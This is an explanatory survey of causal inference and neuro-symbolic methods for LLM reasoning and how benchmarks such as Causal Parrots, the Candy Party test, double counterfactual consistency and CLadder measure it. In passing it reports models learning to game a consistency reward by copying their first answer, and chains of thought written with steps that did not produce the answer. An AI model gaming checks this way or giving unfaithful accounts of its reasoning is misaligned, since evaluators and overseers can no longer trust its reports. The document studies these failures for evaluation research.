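# Causal Inference and Neuro-Symbolic Methods for Reliable Reasoning in Generative AI, and How They Are Evaluated

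## What causal and neuro-symbolic methods promise for AI reasoning

Causal inference is the study of how to work out causes and effects from data, such as whether a drug cures a disease, how doubling a price would affect sales, or whether a patient who died would have lived without the treatment. Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, with programs that apply explicit rules to symbols. Researchers have applied both to large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text and that people now use to answer questions and write code and proofs. Many current LLMs are reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

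Causal and neuro-symbolic methods both promise reliability. LLMs often answer a question correctly and then fail on a nearly identical one. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, points to tests in which changing only the naming convention dramatically altered performance. Such a change would hardly affect someone who had reasoned through the original problem. LLMs must therefore reach some correct answers without this kind of reasoning, and the answers alone do not show which ones.

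### What a correct answer shows

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) ran into this difficulty in *Causal Parrots* when they tested Luminous, a model from Aleph Alpha, on 20 questions of the type "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?" Luminous got half of them right, and 75% with one worked example in the prompt. But answering "yes" to every question also scores 75%, and the researchers concluded that the example had pushed Luminous towards giving the same answer every time without improving its understanding.

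A shortcut is a surface pattern that predicts the right answer without the intended reasoning. Models can pick up shortcuts from training or from a prompt. *Corr2Cause* tests whether a model can infer causes from a list of stated correlations. According to *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026), seventeen LLMs scored near chance on this test, while models trained on its questions scored high until the variables were renamed or the text was paraphrased.

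GPT-4 answered all 20 of the "does A cause C" questions correctly, but Zečević and colleagues could not tell how to interpret the result. The model's training data may have been contaminated, meaning that it included the test questions or others from the same source. An earlier version of their paper was already online when OpenAI trained GPT-4, and they had sent their questions to OpenAI's servers while testing older models, but they had no way to prove contamination.

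Shortcuts and contamination both weaken a test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability its makers say it measures. One remedy is procedural generation, in which a program produces new questions and their answers. This keeps the exact questions out of the training data, but a program that fills in templates can introduce new shortcuts. CLadder, a 2023 set of generated causal questions, carries this risk. Reading a model's chain of thought does not reliably show how it reached its answer either, because the model can write plausible steps that played no part in producing that answer.

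### Causes, interventions and counterfactuals

Causal methods begin with a formal description of the problem. A structural causal model consists of variables, equations that specify how each variable depends on its causes, and a probability distribution over the outside factors that the equations don't explain. Drawing an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects gives the causal graph, which usually has no cycles.

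Zečević and colleagues illustrate the idea with a correlation of 0.791 between a country's chocolate consumption per head and its number of Nobel laureates per ten million people. A model in which chocolate produces laureates fits those figures reasonably well, but most people would believe another model that also fits, in which national wealth raises both. In the second model, wealth is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables vary together even if neither affects the other.

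An intervention, written do(X=x), sets a variable to a value from outside. In the model, X=x replaces the equation for X, and every other equation stays the same. Finding a country where people eat little chocolate is an observation, while making people in Switzerland stop eating it would be an intervention. A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a particular case if some variable had been different.

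The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of this framework, sorts causal questions into three levels in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2019). Association (seeing), written P(y|x), concerns what we can infer from one observation about another, for example that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention (doing), written P(y|do(x)), covers questions such as what would happen if a shop doubled its price. Past sales cannot answer that question, because customers may react to the new price in ways the old records don't capture. Counterfactuals (imagining) include questions such as whether the aspirin stopped my headache. An answer at a higher level also answers the matching question at a lower level, but not the reverse. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still uses the scheme almost unchanged.

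### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has records on 1,000 patients. X=1 means the patient took a certain drug, Y=1 means the patient recovered, and Z=1 means the patient arrived with only a low fever. Half the patients have a low fever. Doctors give the drug to 90% of them and to 10% of those with a high fever. Fever therefore affects who gets the drug, and both fever and the drug affect recovery.

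| Fever on arrival | Drug | Patients | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (Z=1) | Yes (X=1) | 450 | 315 | 0.7 |
| Low (Z=1) | No (X=0) | 50 | 40 | 0.8 |
| High (Z=0) | Yes (X=1) | 50 | 10 | 0.2 |
| High (Z=0) | No (X=0) | 450 | 135 | 0.3 |

Of the 500 patients who took the drug, 325 recovered (0.65), compared with 175 of the 500 who didn't take it (0.35). Yet within each fever group, the patients who took the drug did worse. The overall recovery rate was higher with the drug because doctors gave it mostly to people who were likely to recover anyway.

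In symbols, the observed rate averages the two fever groups, weighting each by its share among the patients who actually took the drug (or actually did not):

P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.65

P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.35

Now suppose the hospital gives the drug to everyone. Fever no longer influences who takes it, so the right weights are the shares of the two fever groups among all patients, which are one half each. This is the adjustment formula, which Pearl derives for the same three-variable graph with gender in the place of fever:

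P(Y=1 | do(X=x)) = Σ_z P(Y=1 | X=x, Z=z) × P(Z=z)

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.45

P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55

The average treatment effect, the difference between the two, is −0.10, whereas the difference in the raw records is +0.30. Calculating a causal effect takes two steps. Identification determines whether the available data can yield the causal quantity, and by what formula. Estimation then computes it, usually from a limited sample. For some graphs no formula exists, and identification fails however much data there is.

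Even a very good statistical program cannot find the right adjustment by itself, as a small change to the story shows. Suppose the nurses took each patient's temperature the day after treatment, and the drug brings fevers down. The arrow now runs from the drug to fever, yet every number in the table can stay the same. If nothing else influences both who takes the drug and who recovers, giving it to everyone produces a recovery rate of 0.65, against 0.35 for giving it to no one. Adjusting for fever would now be a mistake, because it would remove the route by which the drug works. The same records fit both stories, but the right treatment is the opposite in each, so choosing between them requires knowing when the nurses took the temperatures, and neither more patients nor a larger neural network can substitute for that knowledge.

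Counterfactuals need still more information. Suppose a low-fever patient in the first story took the drug and did not recover, and we want to know whether she would have recovered without it. A perfect trial would show that 30 in 100 low-fever patients fail to recover with the drug and 20 in 100 without it. It would not show how much these two groups overlap, so the structural equations have to specify that. If the 20 all belong to the 30, her chance of recovering without the drug was one in three. If none of them do, she would certainly have recovered.

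### Joining a language model to explicit rules

A neuro-symbolic method combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) surveys dozens of such designs for LLMs alone. The position of the rules in the design matters most for judging reliability.

In some systems, such as the logic-puzzle system Logic-LM, an LLM translates the question into formal statements of facts and constraints, a step known as formalisation. A solver, which is a program that applies fixed rules, then derives the answer from those statements. The answer is sure to follow from the formal statements, but they match the original question only if the LLM translated it correctly.

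In other systems, the model proposes answers and a checker verifies them. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad mathematics, uses proposals from a language model to search for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A bad proposal wastes time but does no other harm, because the checker rejects it. This approach works only where someone has specified precisely what counts as correct.

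Rules can also enter during training. The usual way is to add a penalty to the loss, the number that training tries to make small:

loss = prediction error + λ × (degree to which the output breaks the rules)

where λ sets how much the rules count. A network that compares the heights of towers might pay a penalty whenever it rates A above B and B above C but not A above C. Bougzime, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Generative AI through Neuro-Symbolic Architectures*, write that such training ensures that outputs agree with the rules. That is too strong. A penalty makes violations rarer in training, and nothing enforces the rule afterwards. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, who favour neuro-symbolic methods, concede that a trained network may not obey the rules in its loss function and may learn properties its designers did not intend.

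It is unclear which systems count as neuro-symbolic. Many LLMs now write and run a program to get an answer, and Belle and Marcus leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver. According to d'Avila Garcez, an LLM that only takes in and produces text is not neuro-symbolic, but a system that also executes the code it writes can be. If running code counts, much ordinary practice is already neuro-symbolic, which makes the claim that AI needs such methods easier to defend but less interesting.

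### The dispute over what is missing

Belle, a computer scientist at Edinburgh, and Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of pure deep learning, call neuro-symbolic AI "likely necessary for progress" but not sufficient on its own. They argue that logical reasoning must still work when one name is swapped for another and must follow rules such as transitivity. Because LLMs do this unreliably, they conclude that a solver separate from the LLM is unavoidable. The failures they cite come from studies published between 2022 and 2025, on models that newer ones have since replaced. Their argument about guarantees is less likely to become outdated, because a network that computes probabilities can always assign some probability to an output that breaks a rule.

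d'Avila Garcez adds an argument about length. An LLM feeds its own output back in as input, so small errors build up. If each step of a chain were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of 50 steps would come out right only about 60% of the time, while a program that applies an exact rule loses nothing at any length. (A model that goes back and checks its own steps can do better than this arithmetic suggests.) His preferred remedy is to extract rules from the network as it learns, reason with them and train them back in. But he grants that extraction from something the size of an LLM is "a daunting task, if not impossible", which leaves external solvers and checkers as the practical option for now.

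In 2019, Pearl argued that systems operating in a purely statistical mode could not represent questions about interventions, let alone answer them. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) maintains this position in its strongest form, calling practically all current LLMs "provably restricted to Level 1 inference".

Pearl himself has given up part of it. When Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, asked him about ChatGPT, he replied that the old restrictions no longer held, because "text may contain information on levels two and three". He had asked it whether a prisoner facing a firing squad would have lived if one of the two riflemen had held his fire. After some prompting, it correctly explained that the other rifleman's shot would have killed him. Pearl still maintained that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own and would need prompting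 from scratch on a problem about inoculations with the same structure. His concession means that the 2026 paper's proof does not apply to LLMs. The impossibility result holds for a system that has only observations of the variables, like the bare table of fever patients. An LLM is also trained on medical trials and textbooks, and a user can tell it which variables cause which.

*Causal Parrots*, published a month before that interview, turned the same loophole into a theory. Zečević and colleagues define a "meta" structural causal model, whose variables hold facts about another causal model. An encyclopedia is a rough example. Someone who has read that wealth drives both chocolate eating and Nobel prizes, and that neither affects the other, can say without seeing any data that a national chocolate campaign would do nothing for science. The researchers call LLMs parrots because they conjecture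 that an LLM gets a causal question right only because the fact was in its training text and repeating it lowered the training error.

They admit that proving the conjecture would require tracing the relevant facts in the training data, which they consider nearly infeasible, so they tested only how well LLMs answer questions. The older models did poorly, and GPT-3's answers about which variables cause which changed with the wording of the question. One result counts against the conjecture, though. They wrote six questions about causal chains between invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg, so no training text could contain facts about them. GPT-3 got none of them right and GPT-4 got all six. Six easy questions are limited evidence, but GPT-4 must at least have applied a pattern of inference from other cases. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues,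 more mildly than the parrot theory, that what LLMs learn from text is association, which is often enough to imitate human causal reasoning.

Others think deep learning can produce reasoning, not just an imitation of it. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer, held in a 2019 debate with Marcus that step-by-step reasoning was possible within deep learning, according to Bougzime and colleagues. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* (2025), defines reasoning as drawing conclusions by generating inferences from observations, and argues that LLMs do it in their own way, much as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. He was responding to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 Apple paper that made puzzles harder until reasoning models collapsed. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves to solve with n discs, so the models could not have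 written out the whole solution for large towers within their output limit, whatever their ability. Lambert also makes the more general argument that showing individual failures "cannot be a proof of absence".

Lambert is right about that, but it doesn't address Belle and Marcus's main worry. If a bank wants an LLM to apply its lending rules, knowing that the LLM can reason is little help when one decision in fifty is still wrong. Lambert also agrees with the critics that a coherent chain of thought is weak evidence of reasoning, since a trivial program could produce something that looks like one. He relies instead on success on real tasks, but shortcuts or contamination could also explain that success. Questions that change the causal structure and almost nothing else provide better evidence. For example, a pair of questions about the fever table could ask for the recovery rate if everyone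 takes the drug. A model that works from the causal graph should answer 0.45 if the nurses took temperatures before treatment and 0.65 if they took them the day after.

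## Measuring necessity, sufficiency and consistency in a model's answers

A cause can be necessary for an effect, sufficient for it, or both. Oxygen is necessary for a house fire but not sufficient, since most rooms never burn. A lit match in a can of petrol is sufficient but not necessary, because sparks also start fires. Pearl defined probabilities of necessity and sufficiency in 1999, and researchers have since used them to score language models. If a model's answer depends on a condition as it should, adding or removing that condition should change the answer in the right cases and no others.

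### The probabilities of causation

Let X and Y each be 0 (false) or 1 (true). Write Y₁ for the value Y would take under do(X=1), and Y₀ for its value under do(X=0). Then:

Probability of necessity: PN = P(Y₀=0 | X=1, Y=1)

Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(Y₁=1 | X=0, Y=0)

Probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = P(Y₁=1 and Y₀=0)

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that the cause would have produced the effect, given that neither occurred. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of all cases in which the effect would occur with the cause but not without it.

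*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) works through the case of Bob, a man with bad credit whose loan application fails. His bad credit has a probability of necessity (PN) of 0.90, so with good credit he would very probably have got the loan. His gender has a PN of 0. The probability of sufficiency (PS) of his bad credit is 0.955 rather than 1 because the lender makes an exception for 5% of men who fail the credit check. The PS of his gender is undefined because computing it would require a woman with bad credit who got a loan, and the model of the lender contains none.

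As in the hospital example, even a perfect trial generally only narrows these probabilities to a range. They become exact under monotonicity, the assumption that changing X from 0 to 1 never changes Y from 1 to 0:

PN = [P(Y=1) − P(Y=1 | do(X=0))] / P(X=1, Y=1)

PS = [P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) − P(Y=1)] / P(X=0, Y=0)

PNS = P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(X=0))

The last line is also the formula for the average treatment effect, so under monotonicity the two are the same number.

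For the low-fever patients in that example, suppose the effect is failing to recover. PN is then the chance that the patient who took the drug would have recovered without it. Under monotonicity, which here means that the drug never rescues anyone, PN is one in three, the bottom of its range. Of every 100 patients, 80 recover without the drug and 10 of those would fail to recover with it, so PS is 10/80 and PNS is 0.10.

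### A language model as a simulator of counterfactuals

Measuring PN for a drug takes patient records and a trial. In arithmetic, the rules can serve as the causal model, so a short program can compute every answer and what it would be if a condition changed. González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, collected the same two sets of answers from LLMs. They asked each question once as it stood and once with a condition changed, then computed PN and PS from the yes-or-no replies, treating them as observed data. The LLM only answers the questions, and the researchers check whether its answers depend on the condition as strongly as the correct answers do.

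Their simplest test uses the rule that a number divisible by both 2 and 3 is divisible by 6. X=1 means that a number is divisible by 3, and Y=1 that it is divisible by 6. A direct question is whether 6 divides 10. The counterfactual version tells the model to imagine that 10 has 3 as a prime factor and keeps all its other prime factors, which makes the right answer yes. For a number that already has 3 as a factor, the counterfactual version takes it away. These are the true counts for the integers from 1 to 400:

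| | Not divisible by 6 | Divisible by 6 |
|---|---|---|
| As they are: not divisible by 3 | 267 | 0 |
| As they are: divisible by 3 | 67 | 66 |
| After removing the factor 3 | 133 | 0 |
| After adding the factor 3 | 133 | 134 |

In the real numbers, P(Y=1) is 66/400, or 0.165. If no number had 3 as a factor, none would be divisible by 6, so P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) is 0. If they all had it, the 66 that are already multiples of 6 would remain so and 134 others would join them. That makes 200, all the even numbers, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.5. The formulas give:

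PN = (0.165 − 0) / 0.165 = 1

PS = (0.5 − 0.165) / 0.6675 ≈ 0.50

The factor 3 is therefore always necessary and is sufficient about half the time. GPT-4's answers gave a PN of 0.984 and a PS of 0.505. Its direct answers gave exactly the true counts, and one wrong counterfactual answer in each calculation would account for the differences from the true values, giving 65/66 for PN and 135/267 for PS.

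For the numbers 1 to 50, with ten replies to each question, GPT-3.5 was almost flawless on the direct questions but wrong on more than 25% of the counterfactual ones. GPT-4's error rate was low on both. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-3.5 is older, so these figures are of little use for judging current models.

The gap would make sense if GPT-3.5 had learned which small numbers are multiples of 6 without learning a rule it could apply elsewhere. But the counterfactual question is also odd, because giving 10 a factor of 3 would turn it into 30. The answer "no, 6 does not divide 10" may therefore be a rejection of the premise instead of a failure to follow it.

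González and Nori argue that the simpler approach of counting wrong counterfactual answers, without estimating PN and PS, would make the models look better than they are. They demonstrate this by adding random errors to the true counterfactual answers. With a 5% chance of error, the estimated PN fell from 1 to between 0.5 and 0.9. The drop is this large because the errors raise P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) from 0 to about 0.05, which lowers the estimate to about (0.165 − 0.05)/0.165 = 0.70. With a 20% chance of error, the same calculation gives about −0.21, which cannot be a probability. Several estimates from the models' own answers were also negative.

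PN magnifies some errors, but the formulas can also hide errors, because they use only totals and a wrong yes cancels a wrong no. Suppose a model was told to imagine that the numbers had 3 as a factor, but ignored the numbers and said yes to a random half of them. It would say yes about 200 times in 400, which is the correct total, and its PS would be close to 0.50 although half its answers were wrong. The plain error rates, which González and Nori also report, would reveal this.

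They also set harder problems, including whether the sum of three integers M, N and T is even, and whether a birthday party is happy with how its guests share 20 candies. None of the three models they tested (GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) matched the true PN and PS on these problems. The tests may be partly at fault, because the prompt and the paper's description give different rules for what makes the party happy.

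The problem about sums also breaks the monotonicity assumption. Making M even makes the total even if N + T is even, but odd if N + T is odd. The definition gives a PN of 1, because changing M from even to odd always changes whether the total is even, but the monotonicity formula gives (0.5 − 0.5)/0.25 = 0. A model whose answers didn't depend on M would also score 0, which may be why GPT-2, by far the weakest of the three, had an accurate PN on this problem.

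A model's answers can also break monotonicity when the problem does not. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) uses necessity and sufficiency scores to diagnose models that handle images as well as text. It does not assume that LLM reasoning is monotonic, so its necessity score is only a lower bound on PN. Other researchers have used the same probabilities to train models or to judge single steps in a chain of thought.

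### Whether the parts fit the whole

PN and PS each concern one cause and one effect. Many questions involve a chain of causes, and a model can reason correctly about each link but still get the whole chain wrong. *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, ICML 2025) presents a test for this problem based on a property of PNS.

Take a causal graph with one starting cause X and one final effect Y. A cutpoint is a variable whose removal splits the graph, so that everything X does to Y has to pass through it. The part of the graph between one cutpoint and the next is a component, and may itself contain many variables and arrows. Maasch and colleagues prove that if the effects are monotonic and there are no hidden confounders, the PNS for the whole graph is the product of the PNS values for its components. With two cutpoints, C and D:

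PNS(X→Y) = PNS(X→C) × PNS(C→D) × PNS(D→Y)

The proof is easiest to follow on a chain with a single cutpoint, X → C → Y. Under monotonicity, each variable after X is either true regardless of the one before it, false regardless of it, or a copy of it. Y copies X only if C copies X and Y copies C. The outside factors acting on the two links are independent, so the probability that Y copies X is the product of the probabilities that each link copies. Without monotonicity, Y could also match X because X switches C off and the absence of C switches Y on, and the product would omit this case.

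PN and PS do not multiply like this. For the same chain:

1/PN(X→Y) = 1/PN(X→C) × 1/PN(C→Y) + [1/PS(X→C) − 1] × [1/PN(C→Y) − 1]

The necessity of X for Y thus depends partly on how sufficient X is for C and cannot be calculated from the necessity of each link alone.

The test collapses each component into one arrow, which leaves the chain X → C → D → Y. It then adds an arrow from each variable to every later one it doesn't already point to, making six pairs of cause and effect. The researchers estimate the model's PNS for each pair from its yes-or-no answers, as González and Nori did for PN and PS. Multiplying the PNS values along any of the three indirect paths from X to Y (through C, through D, or through both) should give the same number as the PNS estimated directly for X and Y.

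Suppose the true PNS is 0.8 for the link from X to C, 0.5 for C to D and 0.9 for D to Y. The PNS from X to Y is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. The other two paths give the same result, since the PNS is 0.4 from X to D (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36) and 0.45 from C to Y (0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36). A model could get all five of these component values right and still give answers about X and Y that imply a PNS of 0.6 instead of 0.36.

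Comparing a model's estimates with the true values measures what Maasch and colleagues call external validity. Comparing its estimates with each other measures internal consistency. Together they define four profiles, shown here with invented numbers for the same chain:

| Profile | Estimates for the three links | Their product | Estimate for X→Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and consistent | 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
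| Valid but inconsistent | 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Invalid but consistent | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Invalid and inconsistent | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

In practice, the "valid but inconsistent" label describes a model that is right about the parts and their products but wrong about the whole. If every estimate were exactly right, including the one for the whole, they would have to agree.

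### The Candy Party

Maasch and colleagues tried the test on a word problem adapted from the earlier party. Eight guests receive candies. Each is happy with at least seven candies, and all but the first guest, Xinyu, can also be happy because someone else is. If Xinyu is happy, so are Ara, Becca and Celine. Celine is also happy if Ara or Becca is. If Celine is happy, so is Daphne, whose happiness spreads through Emma and Fox to the last guest, Yasmin. Celine and Daphne are the cutpoints. A factual question lists how many candies each guest received and asks whether a guest such as Yasmin is happy. A counterfactual question adds that Xinyu is happy, or unhappy, regardless of the candies.

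The seven models were Phi-3-Mini, four versions of Llama (2, 3, 3.1 and a version of 3.1 trained for mathematics), GPT-4o, and o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. For each pair of guests, the researchers drew 1,000 sets of candy counts, asked a factual and a counterfactual question about each set, and collected five replies to every question. They then estimated PNS by picking one of the five replies at random for each question, and repeated this to get 1,000 estimates. A model passed for a given quantity if at least 90% of its estimates were within 10% of the true value. The estimates all come from the same pool of replies rather than from 1,000 separate experiments, so they show how much a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

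Only o1 was both valid and consistent. None of the other models' estimates for the whole chain from Xinyu to Yasmin were within the 10% limit. At first, no more than 3% of GPT-4o's estimates were valid for any quantity. With two worked examples added to the prompt, on average more than 77% of its estimates for the parts and more than 95% of the products were valid, but still none of its estimates for the whole chain were. The products were valid more often than the estimates multiplied to get them, so some errors in the parts must have cancelled out.

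The replies are more revealing than the percentages. Llama 2 said Celine was unhappy because she wanted at least 7 candies "but got only 10". Llama 3.1 found that Daphne and Celine had too few candies and stopped there, although Xinyu had 10 and would have made them both happy. Even with the worked examples, GPT-4o wrote that Celine was happy and that only Celine could make Daphne happy, but then concluded that Daphne was unhappy. In another reply, it failed to account for Fox, who had 10 candies and could make Yasmin happy.

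For most models, the average error rose steadily with the number of mediators, the guests standing between the cause and the effect. GPT-4o with worked examples was less regular, but still did far worse with six mediators than with three. Losing track of a long chain would produce this pattern, and so would small errors adding up. But part of the rise comes from measuring error relative to the true value. Longer chains have smaller PNS values, since each link multiplies by a number below one, so the same number of mistakes makes a larger relative error. For example, if 20 extra wrong answers in 1,000 shift an estimate by 0.02, that is about 2% of a true value of 0.9 but nearly 6% of 0.36.

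The prompts also told the models to be "as concise as possible". This handicaps a model that has to write out its working to get through eight guests, but it affects o1 much less, because o1 reasons at length before it replies. Two worked examples had a large effect on GPT-4o, which suggests that the style of the reply mattered a good deal. The experiment can't show whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because it had too little room to write out its working.

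### What consistency adds to accuracy

The Candy Party is a single toy problem, and its prompt states the whole causal structure. Maasch and colleagues designed it to show that their method works, and they describe success on such tasks as "necessary but not sufficient" for demonstrating that a model can reason. Success may not even be necessary, because a person who understood the problem perfectly might still make enough careless slips over thousands of questions to exceed a 10% limit.

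The researchers also released CCR.GB, a program that generates new problems of the same kind, including harder ones. Users choose the size of the graph, how the causes combine and how many irrelevant details to include. The problems come in four settings, including a flower garden and a set of clinical notes that require no arithmetic, so a model that fails only on the candy problems may just be bad at arithmetic. All the causal relations are fictitious, so a model can't recall them from its training data. On the project page for *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, Maasch (2025) recommends trying newer reasoning models on more complex graphs, but reports results only for the original seven models.

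The number of replies required may have discouraged people from using the test. A graph with nine cutpoints has 55 pairs of cause and effect, so testing one model at the first experiment's rate of 10,000 replies per pair would take 550,000 replies. Because o1 already passed the eight-guest version, that version is unlikely to distinguish between the much stronger models that have since replaced o1.

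Consistency also probably revealed nothing in this experiment that harder questions would have missed. Questions about Xinyu and Yasmin alone separate o1 from the other six models, which all failed completely on them. The models only answer yes or no about one guest at a time, and the researchers multiply the probabilities and compare the two routes through the graph. A consistency score therefore summarises a model's mistakes, since a model that gets every answer right is bound to be consistent, apart from small differences due to sampling.

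Maasch and colleagues reply that such a summary shows how a model is wrong as well as whether it is. They compare GPT-4o to a student who passes a maths quiz mostly from memory and doesn't notice when two questions are the same. The comparison is fair, but their plot of accuracy against the length of the chain leads to much the same diagnosis. Their argument is stronger for models that are invalid but consistent. If a model's estimates for the whole and for every product are all twice the true value, it has the relation between them right, and marking its answers one by one would not reveal this. No model in the experiment was invalid but consistent.

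Consistency is more useful when the true values are unknown, because the test doesn't need them. But some very poor strategies are perfectly consistent. A model that answered yes to every question would have a PNS of 0 for every pair of guests, because changing the cause never changes its answer, and it would pass the test because 0 × 0 × 0 = 0. Anyone using consistency alone has to rule out such cases separately.

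In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared consistency with accuracy more directly, using a simpler check that they call double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, changes one of its conditions and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. For example, it might answer that six pens at £2 each cost £12, raise the price to £3 and answer £18, then return the price to £2 and answer £12. The check compares only the first and third answers, so it needs no answer key. They tried it on six small open models and compared the results with an accuracy score that counted an answer only if the model gave it twice.

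Accuracy and consistency were related, but which was higher depended on the test. Most models were more accurate than consistent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They were generally more consistent than accurate on CruxEval, which asks about the inputs and outputs of short Python functions. Both scores were low on the competition problems of MATH. Lin and colleagues take the GSM8K result as a sign that the models had memorised answers. That may be right, but the check also requires a model to invent a sensible change to a problem and then reverse it correctly, and in the failures they describe, the model often got the reversal wrong. A model that solves problems well could therefore still score low on consistency because it is bad at editing them.

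They also used the check as a filter, sampling new replies until the first and third answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. This raised accuracy for most models on versions of GSM8K with an added condition or an irrelevant detail. It helped the Llama models but hurt the others on altered CruxEval questions, and had little or no effect on the original GSM8K. The gains suggest that agreement is some evidence that an answer is correct. However, the researchers compared the filter only with the same models answering once, with or without examples in the prompt. It would have been fairer to compare it with taking each model's most common answer from four attempts, because that requires about the same number of attempts and involves no counterfactuals.

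The model can also cheat on this check, because it writes all three answers in one reply and can simply repeat its first answer as its third. When the researchers rewarded models for agreement during training, they had to stop early to keep the models from learning this shortcut, and they found signs of it in a Llama model that they trained for longer. Asking the three questions separately, and passing on only the previous answer each time, would prevent direct copying. However, this takes more computing, and the researchers recommend it only where the risk of such shortcuts is high.

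## CLadder and the shortcuts in generated causal questions

Much of the published evidence that LLMs can reason formally about causes comes from CLadder, a question generator that Jin and colleagues released in 2023. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports that in less than three years, other papers cited CLadder more than 380 times and over 20 studies tested models with its questions. Like the Candy Party, a CLadder question states which variables affect which. It usually supplies probabilities too, so the model has to choose the right formula as well as trace the causal links. The best models now answer more than 90% of the questions correctly, but Clarke and colleagues found that a simple classifier that does no causal reasoning gets 87% right.

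### How CLadder makes a question

According to *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), CLadder's generator first picks a type of query and a classic causal graph, such as one with a confounder or a mediator. Once the probabilities are set, a causal inference engine (a program that applies Pearl's rules) computes the answer, which is always yes or no. The generator then chooses a story that fits the graph and puts the question into English.

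One question, which *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) reproduces, concerns a couple and their alarm clock. The model has to imagine a self-contained world in which the husband directly affects both the wife and the alarm, the wife directly affects the alarm, and nothing else plays a part. The question then lists six probabilities:

| Husband | Chance that the wife sets the alarm | Chance of ringing if she doesn't | Chance of ringing if she does |
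|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't set the alarm | 74% | 8% | 54% |
| Sets the alarm | 24% | 41% | 86% |

It ends: "If we disregard the mediation effect through wife, would husband positively affect alarm clock?" The quantity in question is the natural direct effect. It measures how much the chance of ringing would change if the husband set the alarm while the wife went on behaving as if he hadn't. With H for the husband, W for the wife and A for the alarm:

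NDE = Σ_w P(W=w | H=0) × [P(A=1 | H=1, W=w) − P(A=1 | H=0, W=w)]

NDE = 0.26 × (0.41 − 0.08) + 0.74 × (0.86 − 0.54) ≈ 0.32

The effect is positive, so the answer is yes. A question about the husband's effect through his wife would use the same numbers but have the opposite answer. This natural indirect effect is (0.24 − 0.74) × (0.54 − 0.08) = −0.23, which is negative because she is much less likely to set the alarm if he has. A model therefore has to recognise which quantity the question is about before calculating.

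CLadder has ten types of query, which cover all three of Pearl's levels:

| Query type | What the question asks |
|---|---|
| Marginal | Is the outcome more likely than not overall? |
| Correlation | Is the outcome more likely when we observe the cause? |
| Explaining away | Among cases with the same effect, does one cause make another less likely? |
| Average treatment effect | Would setting the cause make the outcome more likely? |
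| Backdoor adjustment | Is it better to compare all cases at once or group by group? |
| Collider bias | If two causes are correlated among cases selected for their common effect, does one affect the other? |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | Would those who had the treatment have fared differently without it? |
| Natural direct effect | Would the cause change the outcome if the mediator stayed as it was? |
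| Natural indirect effect | Would the cause change the outcome through the mediator alone? |
| Deterministic counterfactual | Under exact rules, would the outcome have occurred if the cause had been different? |

Some versions of the questions make common sense useless. One version replaces a variable with something unrelated, which produces claims such as ear shape affecting tar in the lungs. Another uses invented words, as in "zory affects gwet", an example from *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2025).

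### CausalCoT and the rise in scores

In 2023, GPT-4 answered 62.0% of CLadder's questions correctly. Jin and colleagues raised this to 70.4% with CausalCoT, a prompt that has the model write down the graph, name the type of query, express it in symbols, collect the stated probabilities, derive the formula and calculate the answer. Most of the gain came from questions about association, where accuracy rose from 63.0% to 83.4%. Accuracy rose from 62.8% to 67.5% on interventions, and only from 60.6% to 62.1% on counterfactuals, which go furthest beyond ordinary statistics. Jin and colleagues wrote that LLMs "may still be far from reasoning reliably about causality".

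Scores have since risen. Vamosi ran two open reasoning models of 32 billion parameters on a full set of 10,112 questions. Qwen3 scored 84.2% and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.0%. When the two models debated their answers, their scores rose to 89.4% and 87.5%. Clarke and colleagues tested OpenAI's models on newly generated questions. GPT-3.5 scored 55.5%, GPT-4 scored 71.0%, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on scored 94.7%. In *CausalEval*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) recorded almost the same score, 94.8%, for three graduate students on a sample of 100 questions.

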